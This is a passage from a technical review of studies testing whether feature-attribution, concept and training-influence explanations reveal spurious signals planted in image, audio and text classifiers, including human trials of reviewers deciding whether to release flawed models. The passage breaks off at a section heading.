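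A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the clean model's explanation with the ideal one. For heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with SSIM, a standard index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

They tested four attribution methods. Three were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. The other was Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. These are the results for the hospital tag, with the range for the first three methods followed by Guided Backpropagation in brackets:

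| Measure | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65–0.67 (0.81) | 0.47–0.51 (0.76) | 0.71–0.79 (0.88) |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) | 0.32–0.35 (0.66) | 0.39–0.42 (0.64) |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 (0.68) | 0.45–0.47 (0.69) | 0.59–0.68 (0.73) |
| Clean model's map against the ideal | 0.46–0.56 (0.61) | 0.41–0.48 (0.63) | 0.73–0.77 (0.81) |

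The heat maps of flawed models mark the tag (top row), but those of clean models mark it almost as strongly (bottom row). For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the clean model's maps are closer to the ideal (0.76) than the flawed model's (0.71). A reviewer who sees the tag marked therefore learns little about whether the model is flawed or clean.

The methods did much worse on the blurred background, where known-signal detection fell to between 0.13 and 0.35 across all tasks and methods. These figures are less reliable than those for the tag, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

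Adebayo and colleagues conclude that feature attribution can confirm a model's reliance on a visible signal that the reviewer already suspects. The reviewer has to choose an image that contains the signal and request the explanation for the class the signal indicates. If an X-ray lacks the tag, the model may well treat that as evidence against "pre-puberty", but a heat map has no obvious place to show an absence. A blur is visible, but it is a loss of detail across the whole background, so a heat map that marks the right pixels looks like a map of the background.

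### Concept scores and influential training images

TCAV, the concept method in the same experiment, measures how sensitive a model's prediction of a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the finger joints, the wrist and the two forearm bones in 325 images per concept. When the researchers also supplied the tag or the stripe as a concept, TCAV showed that the flawed models depended on it, and raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. TCAV did poorly at detecting the blur, even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

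When the list of concepts did not include the planted signal, the scores for the anatomical concepts did not reveal the flaw. A statistical test did not detect a difference between the flawed model's scores and the clean model's. This does not show that the scores were the same, since the test may have had too little data to detect a difference. But the result is consistent with how TCAV works, as there is no particular reason to expect the score for "wrist" to change because the model also reads tags.

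As a remedy, Adebayo and colleagues had software propose the concepts by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Newer evidence also suggests that concept scores are weak guides to what a model relies on. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) blacked out concepts such as a smile in photographs and recorded the change in the model's output. The rank correlation between TCAV scores and these changes was 0.19 to 0.32 for faces and 0.03 to 0.12 for everyday scenes. TCAV measures sensitivity to a concept rather than the effect of removing it, so perfect agreement would be surprising, but the agreement here is very weak. They propose measuring the effect of hiding concepts directly, which is in effect an automated intervention test, though it covers only the concepts that the user names.

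Influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on an output, have the same limitation in the 2022 experiment. For all three planted signals, the flawed models' top-ranked training images contained the signal more often when the test image contained it, but someone had to choose such a test image. A common quality check on these rankings, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's true class, improved for the flawed models. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this check could give a reviewer false confidence.

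*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* shows how a reviewer can trace an error to a planted signal, starting from a photograph that lacks it. Its classifier learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch planted in the training photographs, so it often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, could not reveal the reason, because the test photograph contained no patch. The most influential training photograph did contain one, and a map of the pixels that mattered in it highlighted the patch. This method requires the reviewer to start with a known error. Finding such errors takes labelled photographs without the patch, and the model's accuracy on those would already have exposed the fault, which the explanation then helps to diagnose.

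### What a similarity of 0.37 can support

Much of the argument that explanations fail on unknown signals rests on the cause-for-concern results, which support it less well than the paper suggests. A high value is supposed to mean that the flawed model's maps look like the clean model's, so a reviewer gets no warning. For three of the four methods, the values for the tag lie between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or little more by the paper's own rule of thumb. Taken at face value, these values mean that the two models' maps look rather different. Only the values for Guided Backpropagation, 0.64 to 0.75, fit the claim that the maps look alike.

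The low values don't show that the maps give a warning either, because two clean networks that start from different random weights may also produce maps with a similarity of only 0.37. That value would be striking if clean pairs typically scored 0.9, but not if they scored 0.4. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind, enough to measure this baseline, but don't report it. A reviewer with a single model to vet also has no clean version to compare it with.

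SSIM itself adds to the difficulty. For two maps $a$ and $b$ it computes, within small windows,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. For pixel values between 0 and 1, $C_2$ is normally 0.0009. Take two unrelated maps with equal means. If their values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the index is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. If the maps are faint, with a standard deviation of 0.01, it is 0.0009/0.0011, or about 0.82. The same number can therefore reflect a real resemblance or just two pale maps.

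Another problem with the word "unknown" is that the cause-for-concern measure uses only images without the signal, but a reviewer who has never thought about hospital tags would still usually see some, because the held-out images come from the same contaminated source. For that reviewer, the other rows of the table matter more. There the explanations highlight the tag, but they also highlight it for clean models. Adebayo and colleagues also tested, with 200 participants, whether people notice the tag.

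### Letting a classifier read the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting that the three measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared across types of explanation. To show this, they built artificial explanation methods whose quality they controlled. An ideal heat map scored 1.000 on known-signal detection, and a heat map of pure random noise scored 0.965. The two scored 0.991 and 0.996 on the cause-for-concern measure. Adebayo and colleagues had reported near-zero SSIM for random images, and the effect of faint maps may explain the discrepancy.

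Their alternative replaces the similarity index with a second classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean models on simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict which kind had produced each explanation. Its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models is the Explainer Divergence Score. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the random heat map scored 0.512.

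The score has a basis in information theory. With a perfect classifier, the average loss in bits would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}\left(P_{\text{flawed}},\, P_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 when the two sets of explanations have the same distribution to 1 when they never overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of perfection for this to be usable, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

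| Explanation | Flat shapes: square, stripe, noise | 3D scenes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

All of these results are above chance. In the 3D scenes, the classifier identified flawed models from their heat maps at least 98% of the time, even when the images lacked the planted signal and came from classes unrelated to it. This experiment also supplies the baseline missing from the earlier one. The clean models differ in their random starting weights, so the classifier can succeed on new models only if the flaw changes the maps in a way that random variation does not.

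The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often cannot see the information their classifier uses. The flaw was also known in advance, because the classifier had trained on explanations from 70 models with exactly the same flaw. A reviewer who could build 70 such models would already suspect the flaw, and could check for it much more easily by adding the signal to some images and watching the output. The result shows that heat maps for toy images contain traces of a flaw, but it doesn't give a reviewer a way to read those traces.

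### Successes with compact signals

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) judged one method more favourably. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and planted a signal (a tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction) in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images. The test images contained the signal in the same proportion, so accuracy rose rather than fell as the flaw grew worse, and was almost perfect at 100%.

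The main measure is the share of the signal's pixels that fall within the top 10% of the map, counting only images where adding the signal flips the output. A good method should score near zero for a network trained without the signal, and higher the more a network relies on it. SHAP came closest among the five post hoc methods. It did extremely well on tags and poorly on the bright lines, probably because it scores whole patches of the image and a small tag fits inside one. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the signal. In the 2022 table it had the highest known-signal detection, which can make such a method look good, but it also had the highest false-alarm values.

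Sun and colleagues also tested Attri-Net, an inherently interpretable model, which is one designed so that people can see how it reaches its predictions. It produces a map for each disease and makes its diagnoses from a simple weighted sum of the maps. It had the most balanced results, and only its maps marked the bright lines recognisably. This is modest evidence for using interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. The test covered only one such model and one disease, and because Attri-Net is a different network from the one that SHAP explained, the two may have relied on the signal differently.

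Explanations also located a planted flaw in audio. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added coughs to every "happy" clip in a collection of emotional speech. The model's AUC for "happy" (the probability that a random "happy" clip outranks a random clip of another kind) rose from 0.761 to 0.943. They explained each output much as LIME does, using about 3,000 versions of the clip with random stretches silenced. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, meaning that a moment of coughing outranked a moment without coughing in the same clip about 92% of the time.

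Bolaños and colleagues say that this would expose the problem to a developer who knew nothing about it. That is plausible, since anyone who played the highlighted moments would hear coughing. But the 0.92 hit rate was measured on a model known to be flawed. In their one published comparison, a model trained on the original clips gave most weight to the word "great" but also some to the cough, probably because few of its training clips contained coughing.

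SHAP and the audio method both remove pieces of the input, rerun the model, and base their scores on how the output changes. That may be why they did better than gradient methods. But LIME also works this way and did less well than SHAP on the X-rays, so the approach doesn't guarantee success.

### Highlighting what stands out

If explanations also highlight a tag for models without the flaw, they may be responding mostly to the tag's appearance. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, using three versions of the training data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped to predict the label. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent. Models trained on the first version relied on the watermark, as shown by the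 fall in their AUC from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it carried no information.

Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, to the same test images with and without the watermark. Regardless of the data the model had been trained on, the watermark area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2 to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the model, produced similar maps.

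They also reversed how the computer encodes brightness, which leaves the picture unchanged. Some methods, including Integrated Gradients with the watermark-trained models, then assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark.

Some of this highlighting may be faithful. Models trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked images, so the watermark evidently affected their outputs. Models trained with the watermark on half of each class may use that area to subtract the watermark from the animal beneath. Clark and colleagues used one kind of network and default settings, and none of their methods removes patches as SHAP did on the X-rays. Still, a reviewer needs to distinguish a model that uses the watermark as a sign of "dog" from one that doesn't, and the maps were almost no help with that.

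*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) extends the false-alarm test to text and tables. It uses the term "explanatory inversion" for explanations that work backwards from the output rather than reporting how the input led to it. The models are trained on clean data, and a distractor appears only at test time, such as a bright pixel in the corner of every image of one class or the word "peach" in 95% of one class's sentences. An explanation that assigns importance to "peach" is therefore suspect. The paper's proposed correction lowered its inversion score for every dataset and method tested. As with the watermark, though, an unfamiliar word might change a model's output, and the only way to check whether the explanation is a false alarm is to run the model with and without the word.

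### Flaws that are hard to plant

The tests are easier than the reviewer's job because experimenters choose flaws that they can verify and locate. A threshold of 0.85 admits only models that the signal almost completely controls, and the threshold of 0.1 for clean models leaves out everything in between. A real model might fall in that gap, for example by switching its output for a third of the images with a tag. A flaw also doesn't need a large share of the training data. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that networks can learn a spurious pattern from as few as one to three training examples.

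Most planted signals also occupy a known region, so that it is clear what an ideal map would mark. Even the blur stopped at the edge of the subject. But the scanner difference in the breast MRI data affects every pixel, and so do the changes in lightness in a further experiment by Clark and colleagues. In that experiment, a model that had learned to associate darker images with animals and brighter ones with vehicles fell from an AUC of 0.97 to 0.64 when the association no longer held. Most methods gave lightness an importance that depended on how bright the test image was, and hardly at all on whether the model had learned the association.

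Visible signals probably also make the methods look better than they are. If an attribution method favours whatever stands out, it will highlight a bright tag whether or not the model relies on it. Clark and colleagues therefore call for tests in which the planted feature blends into the image. Planting one flaw at a time also simplifies the problem, since a model like the fake-news classifier draws on thousands of weak cues.

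The probability that a highlighted feature is a real flaw depends on how common such flaws are, as well as on the method's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose one model in ten relies on the tag, and a method highlights the tag for 90% of the models that rely on it and 50% of those that don't. Among 1,000 models, the method would highlight the tag for 90 flawed ones and 450 clean ones. Only one in six of these 540 models would have the flaw, and the reviewer would need an intervention test to find out which ones.

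## Studies of people deciding whether a model should be released

Researchers can also test reviewers by showing them a model with a planted flaw, usually alongside explanations of its outputs, and asking whether they would trust, choose or release it. These studies test the last claim behind model vetting, that a reviewer recognises a flaw and acts on it.

### Choosing the better of two classifiers

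Before involving people, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated the decision. They added ten artificial features to a set of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 20% of the reviews of one class and 10% of the other, so it looked informative. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both. They trained pairs of models whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. Validation scores therefore did not show which model was better. A simulated reviewer did well at choosing the better one with LIME explanations, especially when submodular pick chose the cases. But this reviewer recognised every artificial feature it was shown, which a person might not do.

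Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They chose between the newsgroup classifier and a second version trained on posts from which the researchers had removed many of the headers and other misleading features.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
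|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Held-out accuracy favored the classifier that would do worse in the real world. Instead of accuracy figures, each worker saw six posts, with up to six important words marked for each classifier, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The researchers tested four combinations of explanation method and post selection, with 100 workers each. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the output changes, and the posts were selected either at random or by submodular pick.

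Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four combinations, and best with LIME and submodular pick. Most said they decided because one classifier clearly used more meaningful words.

This is good evidence that people without technical training can get something useful from explanations, but the workers had an easier job than a reviewer vetting a model. Words such as "Posting" and "Host" are common and obviously have nothing to do with religion. If six posts were drawn at random from the training set, at least one would contain "Posting" about 77% of the time. The workers also had to choose one of the two classifiers. A real reviewer might well have rejected both, since even the cleaned one misclassified 31% of the web pages.

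Every worker saw explanations, so the trial doesn't show how many would have chosen correctly from the posts and outputs alone. But Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this dataset without noticing the classifier's serious problems. This makes it more likely that the explanations helped.

In an interview for Data Skeptic's *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, Ribeiro mentioned that the name "Keith" appears in 12% of the atheism posts and that nobody with that name posted in the Christianity group. Most people would recognise a name as a bad reason for classifying a post. Some words are harder to judge than "Keith" or "Posting". The classifier also learned that "god" with a small "g" suggests atheism. Ribeiro considered this a useful pattern, but another reviewer could reasonably call it a quirk of how people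 typed in one newsgroup, and the explanation can't show which of them is right.

### Judging a deliberately bad classifier

In the LIME paper's other well-known trial, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people about a single model. The model was a classifier trained to distinguish wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

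The 27 participants were graduate students and professors who worked on machine learning or its applications. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs, eight of which were correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The participants said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each participant had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

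| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is the stronger result. Before seeing explanations, even the participants who mentioned snow also speculated about other cues. According to Data Skeptic, people suggested something in the wolf's eyes or the husky's nose. After seeing the explanations, nearly all participants identified snow as the cue, and with much more certainty.

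The fall in trust is harder to interpret. Seventeen of the 27 participants did not trust the classifier even before seeing an explanation, probably in part because it had just made two mistakes in ten. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such experts who would still trust the classifier after seeing the explanations runs from about 2% to 29%. Participants also answered the same questions before and after the explanations, and some may have guessed the second time that the researchers expected a different answer. The study could have measured this effect with a control group that saw the photographs twice without explanations.

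Later studies have avoided asking participants the same question more than once. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test with a wolf scenario in which each of 84 participants saw only one type of explanation. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs and explanations, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Someone who can predict that a model will call a husky in snow a wolf has in effect found the flaw, but the test does not measure whether that person would then refuse to release the model.

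A more serious gap in the husky trial is that nobody judged a sound classifier. Explanations help a reviewer only if they increase the difference between two approval rates:

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{approve} \mid \text{sound model}) - \Pr(\text{approve} \mid \text{flawed model})$$

Suppose the same 27 people had also judged a good classifier, and that explanations had reduced the number who trusted it from 20 to 13. Seven fewer people would have trusted each classifier, so $\Delta$ would have stayed at 10/27. The explanations would have made participants more suspicious without making them better at telling good models from bad. The husky trial cannot rule this out, although the answers about snow suggest that at least some of the new distrust came from noticing that the classifier relied on snow.

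### Quality testers and dog-breed models

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) included a sound model among those participants judged. The study asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. They came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. For each model, they saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's outputs and heat maps. They then rated whether the model was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

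The heat maps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. The participants judged five conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers did | Median rating (gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | Trained on ordinary photographs | 4, 4, 3 |
| Background flaw | Gave each breed its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees | 2, 2, 3 |
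| Random labels | Scrambled the training labels | 1, 2, 1 |
| Reset layer | Replaced the top layer's weights with random values | Clear rejection |
| Unfamiliar breeds | Showed a sound model breeds that it had not learned | Not recommended |

In the last three conditions, participants decided mainly by looking at the outputs, which were often plainly wrong. A participant who knows what a beagle looks like can reject a model that labels one a pug without needing an explanation, so these conditions provide little evidence about explanations. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that standard performance measures are enough to detect a fault such as the reset layer, because it makes the model's outputs wrong.

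The background flaw is the useful test, because the researchers showed the model dogs on the backgrounds it had learned, where its answers would mostly be correct but based on the background. Their other measurements suggest that heat maps can reveal this kind of flaw. In a separate experiment, they trained a network on birds pasted onto a sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. It labelled 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal that had appeared on them in training. Heat maps from the three methods that the participants used scored 0.62 to 0.70 for similarity with an ideal map of the background, and 0.83 to 0.85 for similarity with one based on the network's own map of the empty background.

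The participants apparently noticed something similar in the dog-breed model. With each of the three methods, a majority said the heat map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet some still recommended the model, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that participants did not convincingly reject it. The researchers thought that even if a method can reveal a spurious signal, it might not lead to reliable decisions.

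The average ratings, which are in the paper's appendix, make the result look both better and worse than this conclusion suggests.

| Heat map | Sound model | Background flaw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, participants rated the sound model more than 1.5 points higher than the flawed one. That is a large difference on a scale that spans 4 points, though not everyone answered "definitely not" for the flawed model. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the flawed model slightly higher. The researchers did not test whether that reversal was more than chance, but these heat maps clearly did not help participants tell the two models apart.

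The first column may be the most worrying for anyone who wants to use explanations to vet models, because the choice of explanation method changed how people rated a sound model. The model was the same in all three rows, yet its average rating was about a point lower when the heat maps came from Integrated Gradients, a statistically significant difference. An earlier study of 60 people suggests a similar problem. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites it as showing that meaningless explanations can make it harder for people to see how well a system performs.

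Every participant in the 2020 study saw heat maps. The reasons they gave suggest the maps lowered the flawed model's rating, but measuring by how much would require a control group that didn't see them. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that participants may have relied on the model's outputs because dogs are familiar. A reviewer who cannot read a knee X-ray could not judge the outputs that way, and might depend more on the explanations or accept the model's answers.

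### Reviewers with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues published a larger study in 2022, alongside their detection measures, that added the missing control group. Its 200 participants were 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners, 50 others who knew the field well, 47 who knew it slightly and 52 who did not know it at all. About half of all participants had trained a model.

Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to two groups and told only one of them that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants again rated dog-breed models from 1 to 5. They saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV concept scores, the most influential training images, or the model's outputs alone. The median ratings were as follows:

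| What participants saw | No warning: sound model | No warning: flawed model | Warning: sound model | Warning: flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Outputs alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among participants who were not warned, those who saw only the outputs (the control group) gave the flawed model a median rating of 4, the same as the sound one. Each type of explanation lowered the flawed model's median to 3, and the average ratings differed significantly from the control group's, but no group rejected the model. Among participants who were warned, only those with concept scores gave it a median below 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't already know about the spurious signal, and that only concept scores work for people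 who have been warned.

In the later study, they count the concept-score group's median of 2 as a rejection. But participants given gradient and SmoothGrad heat maps in the 2020 study also gave the flawed model a median of 2, and Adebayo and colleagues wrote that those people had not convincingly rejected it. If a median of 2 counts as a rejection, two of the three methods in the earlier study succeeded, and if it doesn't, none of the methods in the later study did. The ratings are less contradictory than these verdicts, since explanations lowered people's opinion of a flawed model by an amount that depended on the method and the flaw.

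SmoothGrad did better in 2020, when the flawed model's median was 2 instead of 3. The flaw may have been easier to notice, since a dog pasted into a canyon is more conspicuous than a small tag. The 2020 participants also had more experience with machine learning, which may have helped. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed.

### Did sound models lose ratings too?

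When people had no warning, influential training images made them warier of both models and no better at distinguishing them. The sound model's median rating was 4 with the outputs alone and 3 with the training images, and the flawed model's median fell by the same amount.

Heat maps and concept scores did better. Without a warning, the median for the sound model stayed at 4 while the median for the flawed model fell to 3, whereas the control group showed no difference between the two. So unwarned reviewers got some useful information from these explanations, though they did not reject the flawed model. This interpretation is more favourable to explanations than the paper's own conclusion.

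On these figures, adding a warning to concept scores made people stricter without improving their judgement. The warning reduced the flawed model's median from 3 to 2, which looks more like a success than any other result, but it also reduced the sound model's from 4 to 3, so the difference between them remained one point.

Being stricter can still be worthwhile, depending on what a mistake costs. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of candidate models is flawed, releasing a sound model is worth $b$, and releasing a flawed one costs $c$. If an explanation reduces the approval rate of both kinds by the same amount $\delta$, the expected value per candidate changes by

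$$\delta\left[\pi c - (1-\pi)b\right]$$

Suppose one model in ten is flawed and each sound release brings 1 unit of benefit. If a flawed release does 5 units of harm, the expected net harm of releasing a model picked at random is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so general suspicion makes outcomes worse. If it does 20 units of harm, as it might in medicine, the expected net harm is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and suspicion helps. General suspicion therefore helps only when releasing a random model would do more harm than good. A company in that position could become stricter without explanations by telling its reviewers to approve fewer models.

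All of these comparisons use medians of whole numbers, which are coarse. The median can change from 3 to 4 when the share of a group choosing 3 or lower falls from 51% to 49%, so two groups that differ by a full point in the table may have answered almost identically. A median also doesn't show how many people would have released the model. Where it is 3, anything from none to nearly half of the group may have chosen 4 or 5.

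The control group that was warned about spurious signals saw only the models' outputs, and gave the flawed model a 4 and the sound one a 3. It is hard to see why the warning would make people prefer the model that relied on a spurious signal, which is a reason not to read too much into single cells.

### Why people hesitate to reject a flawed model

A middling rating can be a sensible response to mixed evidence. Participants saw a model whose answers were apparently right but whose explanations looked odd. The heat-map tests with planted flaws showed that maps also highlight a tag when a model doesn't rely on it, so a reviewer who knew this would be right not to reject a model on its heat maps alone. The next step would be an intervention test, such as putting the dog on a different background and running the model again, but participants in the rating studies had no way to ask for one.

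People may also fail to recognise what they see. The warning should have helped, but it made no difference to the medians among those who saw heat maps. Concept scores may be easier to act on after a warning because they are named. A bar labelled "tag" beside the bars for a dog's features needs less interpretation than a bright patch on a map. But this only helps if somebody has thought to test for the tag.

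Better explanations might not remove the difficulty. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people struggled to spot the mistakes of a linear model that predicts house prices, even when they could see its coefficients. The coefficients fully describe how a linear model works, so the participants had trouble using an explanation that was entirely correct.

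The answers also had few consequences, so a participant who was unsure could simply choose 3, whereas a company has to either release the model or not. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes a design that forces a decision. Participants predict how many bicycles a rental scheme will hire out, and in one condition they choose once whether to use a model's predictions for the whole task. Those who accept the model cannot adjust its predictions, and their bonus depends on those predictions. Those who decline must make their own predictions without seeing the model's. Only some participants can see how the model works.

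That is close to a deployment decision, since people accept or refuse a whole model and bear the consequences. However, the study concerns people's reluctance to use algorithms, and its transparent model is inherently interpretable. Repeating the procedure with both sound and flawed models, and giving some participants post hoc explanations, would answer the question the rating studies leave open.

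### Flaws that most cases do not show

The human trials also made the flaw easy to encounter. In the husky trial, some photographs had snow and others did not. In the 2020 study, all the dogs shown for the background flaw stood in front of the planted scenes. Idahl and colleagues object that such studies assume someone has already chosen the right cases for the reviewer, which requires knowing the flaw.

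They demonstrate the problem with a flaw that looks natural. They removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a collection of film reviews. A language model trained on the rest learned to treat "movie" as a sign of praise. Its accuracy on test reviews containing the word fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. But fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contain the word. A reviewer who read explanations for six randomly chosen reviews, the same as the number of posts in the newsgroup trial, would have at most an 18% chance of seeing it at all.

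This flaw is also harder to recognise than the ones in most of the trials. Idahl and colleagues contrast it with a common type of planted flaw, in which researchers insert "text" into every positive sentence and "video" into every negative one. This makes the sentences ungrammatical, so people are likely to notice the inserted word without any explanation. "Movie" fits naturally in a film review, and someone who saw it marked in a single favourable review could easily accept it as relevant.

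The human trials are therefore best read as an upper limit on how well reviewers can use explanations to judge flawed models. Reviewers were shown cases that exhibited the flaw, and it was usually conspicuous. Even so, their responses ranged from nearly unanimous rejection of the husky classifier to indecision about the dog-breed models. They would probably do worse if the flaw were rare or looked natural and no one had picked out cases that showed it.

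### Data scientists and company practice

People who vet models for a living should do better than crowd workers, but the trials offer only indirect evidence of this. All 27 participants in the husky trial had relevant training, and they were good at naming the cue. Most participants in the 2020 study also had relevant training, but Integrated Gradients still misled them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a 2023 study in which 36 people with varied backgrounds used explanations of an AutoML system (software that builds models automatically). The explanations improved only the machine-learning experts' understanding of the learning process. So people may need expertise to benefit from some explanations, but expertise may not be enough to protect them from misleading ones.

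Companies mostly use explanations for debugging rather than for release decisions. Idahl and colleagues cite 2020 research by Bhatt and colleagues on deployed systems, which found that the main users were engineers and scientists debugging their own models. These users can tolerate many false alarms, because checking each one may take only a few more runs of the model. A reviewer who must approve or reject a finished model may not have the access or the time to investigate an odd heat map.

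The remaining trial in the LIME paper resembles debugging, and its results were encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations of the original newsgroup classifier and asked which words it should stop using. Each worker saw ten posts with ten marked words per post. The researchers deleted the chosen words, retrained the classifier and showed the new version to other workers. The first round had ten workers and produced ten classifiers. In each of the next two rounds, five more workers edited each classifier from the previous round, which produced 50 classifiers and then 250.

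Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. The classifiers got better at labelling the new web pages, and improved more when submodular pick chose the posts. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete. At least half of them chose 174 of the about 200 words deleted with submodular pick. Later workers also made up for earlier workers' bad choices.

The workers in this trial picked out words that looked irrelevant, but they did not have to decide whether the classifier was good enough. A wrong guess did little harm because the next round could correct it. The researchers checked whether the deletions had helped by running each new classifier on the web pages, which the workers never saw or knew about. The same test shows, without any explanations, that the original classifier was unfit for use, but it does not show which words to remove.

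## Studies of people checking individual predictions

A company can delay releasing a model until it has run more tests, but a doctor looking at a model's output for one patient usually has to accept or reject it straight away. The first evidence that explanations help with this decision came from a simulation rather than from doctors.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers to label reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, then declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if deleting those words from the review changed the prediction. A simulated user saw only an explanation of up to ten words. With LIME, this user subtracted the weights of any untrustworthy words in the explanation and rejected the prediction if the remainder pointed to the other label. For example, the newsgroup post's rating for "atheism" falls from 0.57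 to 0.31 without two header words, so this user would reject that label if those words were declared untrustworthy.

LIME did best for every classifier and on both sets of reviews. Part of its lead came from the rules of the simulation. Two of the three other methods give no weights, so the simulated user rejected any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word. A random list of ten words contains at least one untrustworthy word about 94% of the time, so a user given random lists would reject almost every prediction. LIME also beat the third method, a gradient method that does give weights.

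The simulation assumes that users recognise every untrustworthy word and discount it by exactly the right amount. It counts an output as "trustworthy" if deleting certain words leaves it unchanged, whether or not the output is correct. The result therefore shows that LIME was faithful enough for an ideal user on these tasks, but not that people can tell good reasons from bad ones or that a good reason makes an output more likely to be correct.

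### Accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones

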